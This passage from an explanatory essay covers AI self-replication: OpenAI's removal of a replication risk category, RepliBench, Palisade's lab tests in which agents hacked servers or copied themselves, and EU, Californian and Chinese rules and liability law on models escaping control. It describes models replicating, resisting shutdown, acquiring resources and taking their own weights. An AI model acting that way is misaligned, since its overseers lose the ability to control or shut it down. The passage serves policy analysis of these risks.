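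The stated reason was that the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change. He thought the claim that the threat was too immature was clearly false, because autonomy was emerging rapidly and RepliBench, published the same week, suggested that models were close to replicating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favourable and called the new research categories good, though its author worried that models might undermine their safeguards in ways that are hard to notice.

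RepliBench undermines any claim that replication can't be measured. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be severe is harder to meet, since even NotPetya's damage, at more than $10 billion, was far below hundreds of billions. Nobody has tested how well defenders can clean up AI copies, so it is unclear whether the harm would be impossible to remedy. OpenAI therefore had better grounds for its decision than the immaturity of the threat models, which it could have worked on while continuing to track the risk.

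The definition also leaves out the cases researchers have studied most. It covers a model that survives, replicates, resists shutdown and acquires resources without using abilities from the tracked categories. An agent that hacks into servers, as Palisade's did, might therefore fall under cybersecurity, the category that led OpenAI to strengthen the protection of Astra's weights. An agent that pays for its servers with money from scams fits the replication category better, but OpenAI has set no threshold for that category.

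OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in a document that largely dated from 2023.

### What public rules say

Several laws and official documents cover self-replication, but few oblige anyone to do anything specific about it.

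| Document | Does it name self-replication? | Is it binding? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Yes | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No, but it covers evading control | Yes | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) | Yes | No | None; it gives guidance |
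| Beijing statement on red lines (2024) | Yes | No | None; it calls for a ban |

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its introductory text lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that developers should consider. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model and lists self-replication as one possible source. Signatories must also protect unreleased model weights from insiders, including the model itself. If a model takes its own weights in a serious security breach, the company must report it to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

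These duties apply only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 27 billion weights would pass that threshold after about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Models of the size that copied themselves in Palisade's tests could therefore easily fall below the threshold, although the Commission can designate a model below it that has comparable abilities.

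California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft or escape of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that quietly copied itself to a rented server would probably not meet that condition, though the developer might have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to get out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours to report.

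According to GovAI, company policies served as a foundation for these laws. That makes the companies' decisions about thresholds more important. California requires developers to follow their own frameworks but lets them decide most of the contents, so the law does not require a company to restore a replication threshold it has removed.

In China's framework, a national standards committee warns that AI may one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. The warning closely resembles the 2010 prediction. Developers are not legally required to follow the framework.

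The Beijing statement came from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists. Its signatories, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, held that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule covers what a system can do, even if it never does it. The open models that copied themselves in laboratories therefore already violate it, even though researchers told them to make the copies. A rule based on what systems actually do would be easier to apply, but a violation would be discovered only after a copy existed.

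### Who answers for a copy that nobody runs?

Hod Lipson said in 2010 that Asimov's laws "assume that you program the robot". He was talking about control, but the same difficulty arises with responsibility. Courts normally look for the person who made, sold or used a machine, and a copy made by another copy may have no such person closely connected to it.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a person deliberately releases a replicator. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but a US appeals court ruled in 1991 that intending to access computers without permission was enough for a conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Someone who starts an AI worm could likewise be responsible for the later copies, even if no longer able to stop them.

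Suppose instead that a company's agent copies itself without being told to. The company may have committed no crime, since nobody intended the break-in, but victims could still sue. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case, such as that the company was careless. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make its manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

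Proof may be the main obstacle to holding someone liable. A copy's weights can show which model it is, but not who started the first copy if thousands of people have downloaded that model. Suing the original developer would also be difficult if somebody else had removed the safety training.

Somebody has to remove the copies of a self-replicating program even when nobody can be held responsible for it. One version of PlugX, a family of spying software, spread by itself on USB sticks and kept spreading after its operators had apparently abandoned it. In 2023 the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address that the infected machines were contacting. Over six months, about 2.5 million different internet addresses connected to it. Sekoia could have sent a command to make the program delete itself, but that would have changed strangers' computers without permission, so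 it left the decision to each country's authorities. French officials began a clean-up in 2024, and the FBI obtained court orders to remove PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

This was possible because PlugX still accepted commands from that address. An AI replicator might have no such address. Officials would then have to deal with the machines' owners or internet providers, under the laws of each country where a copy was running.
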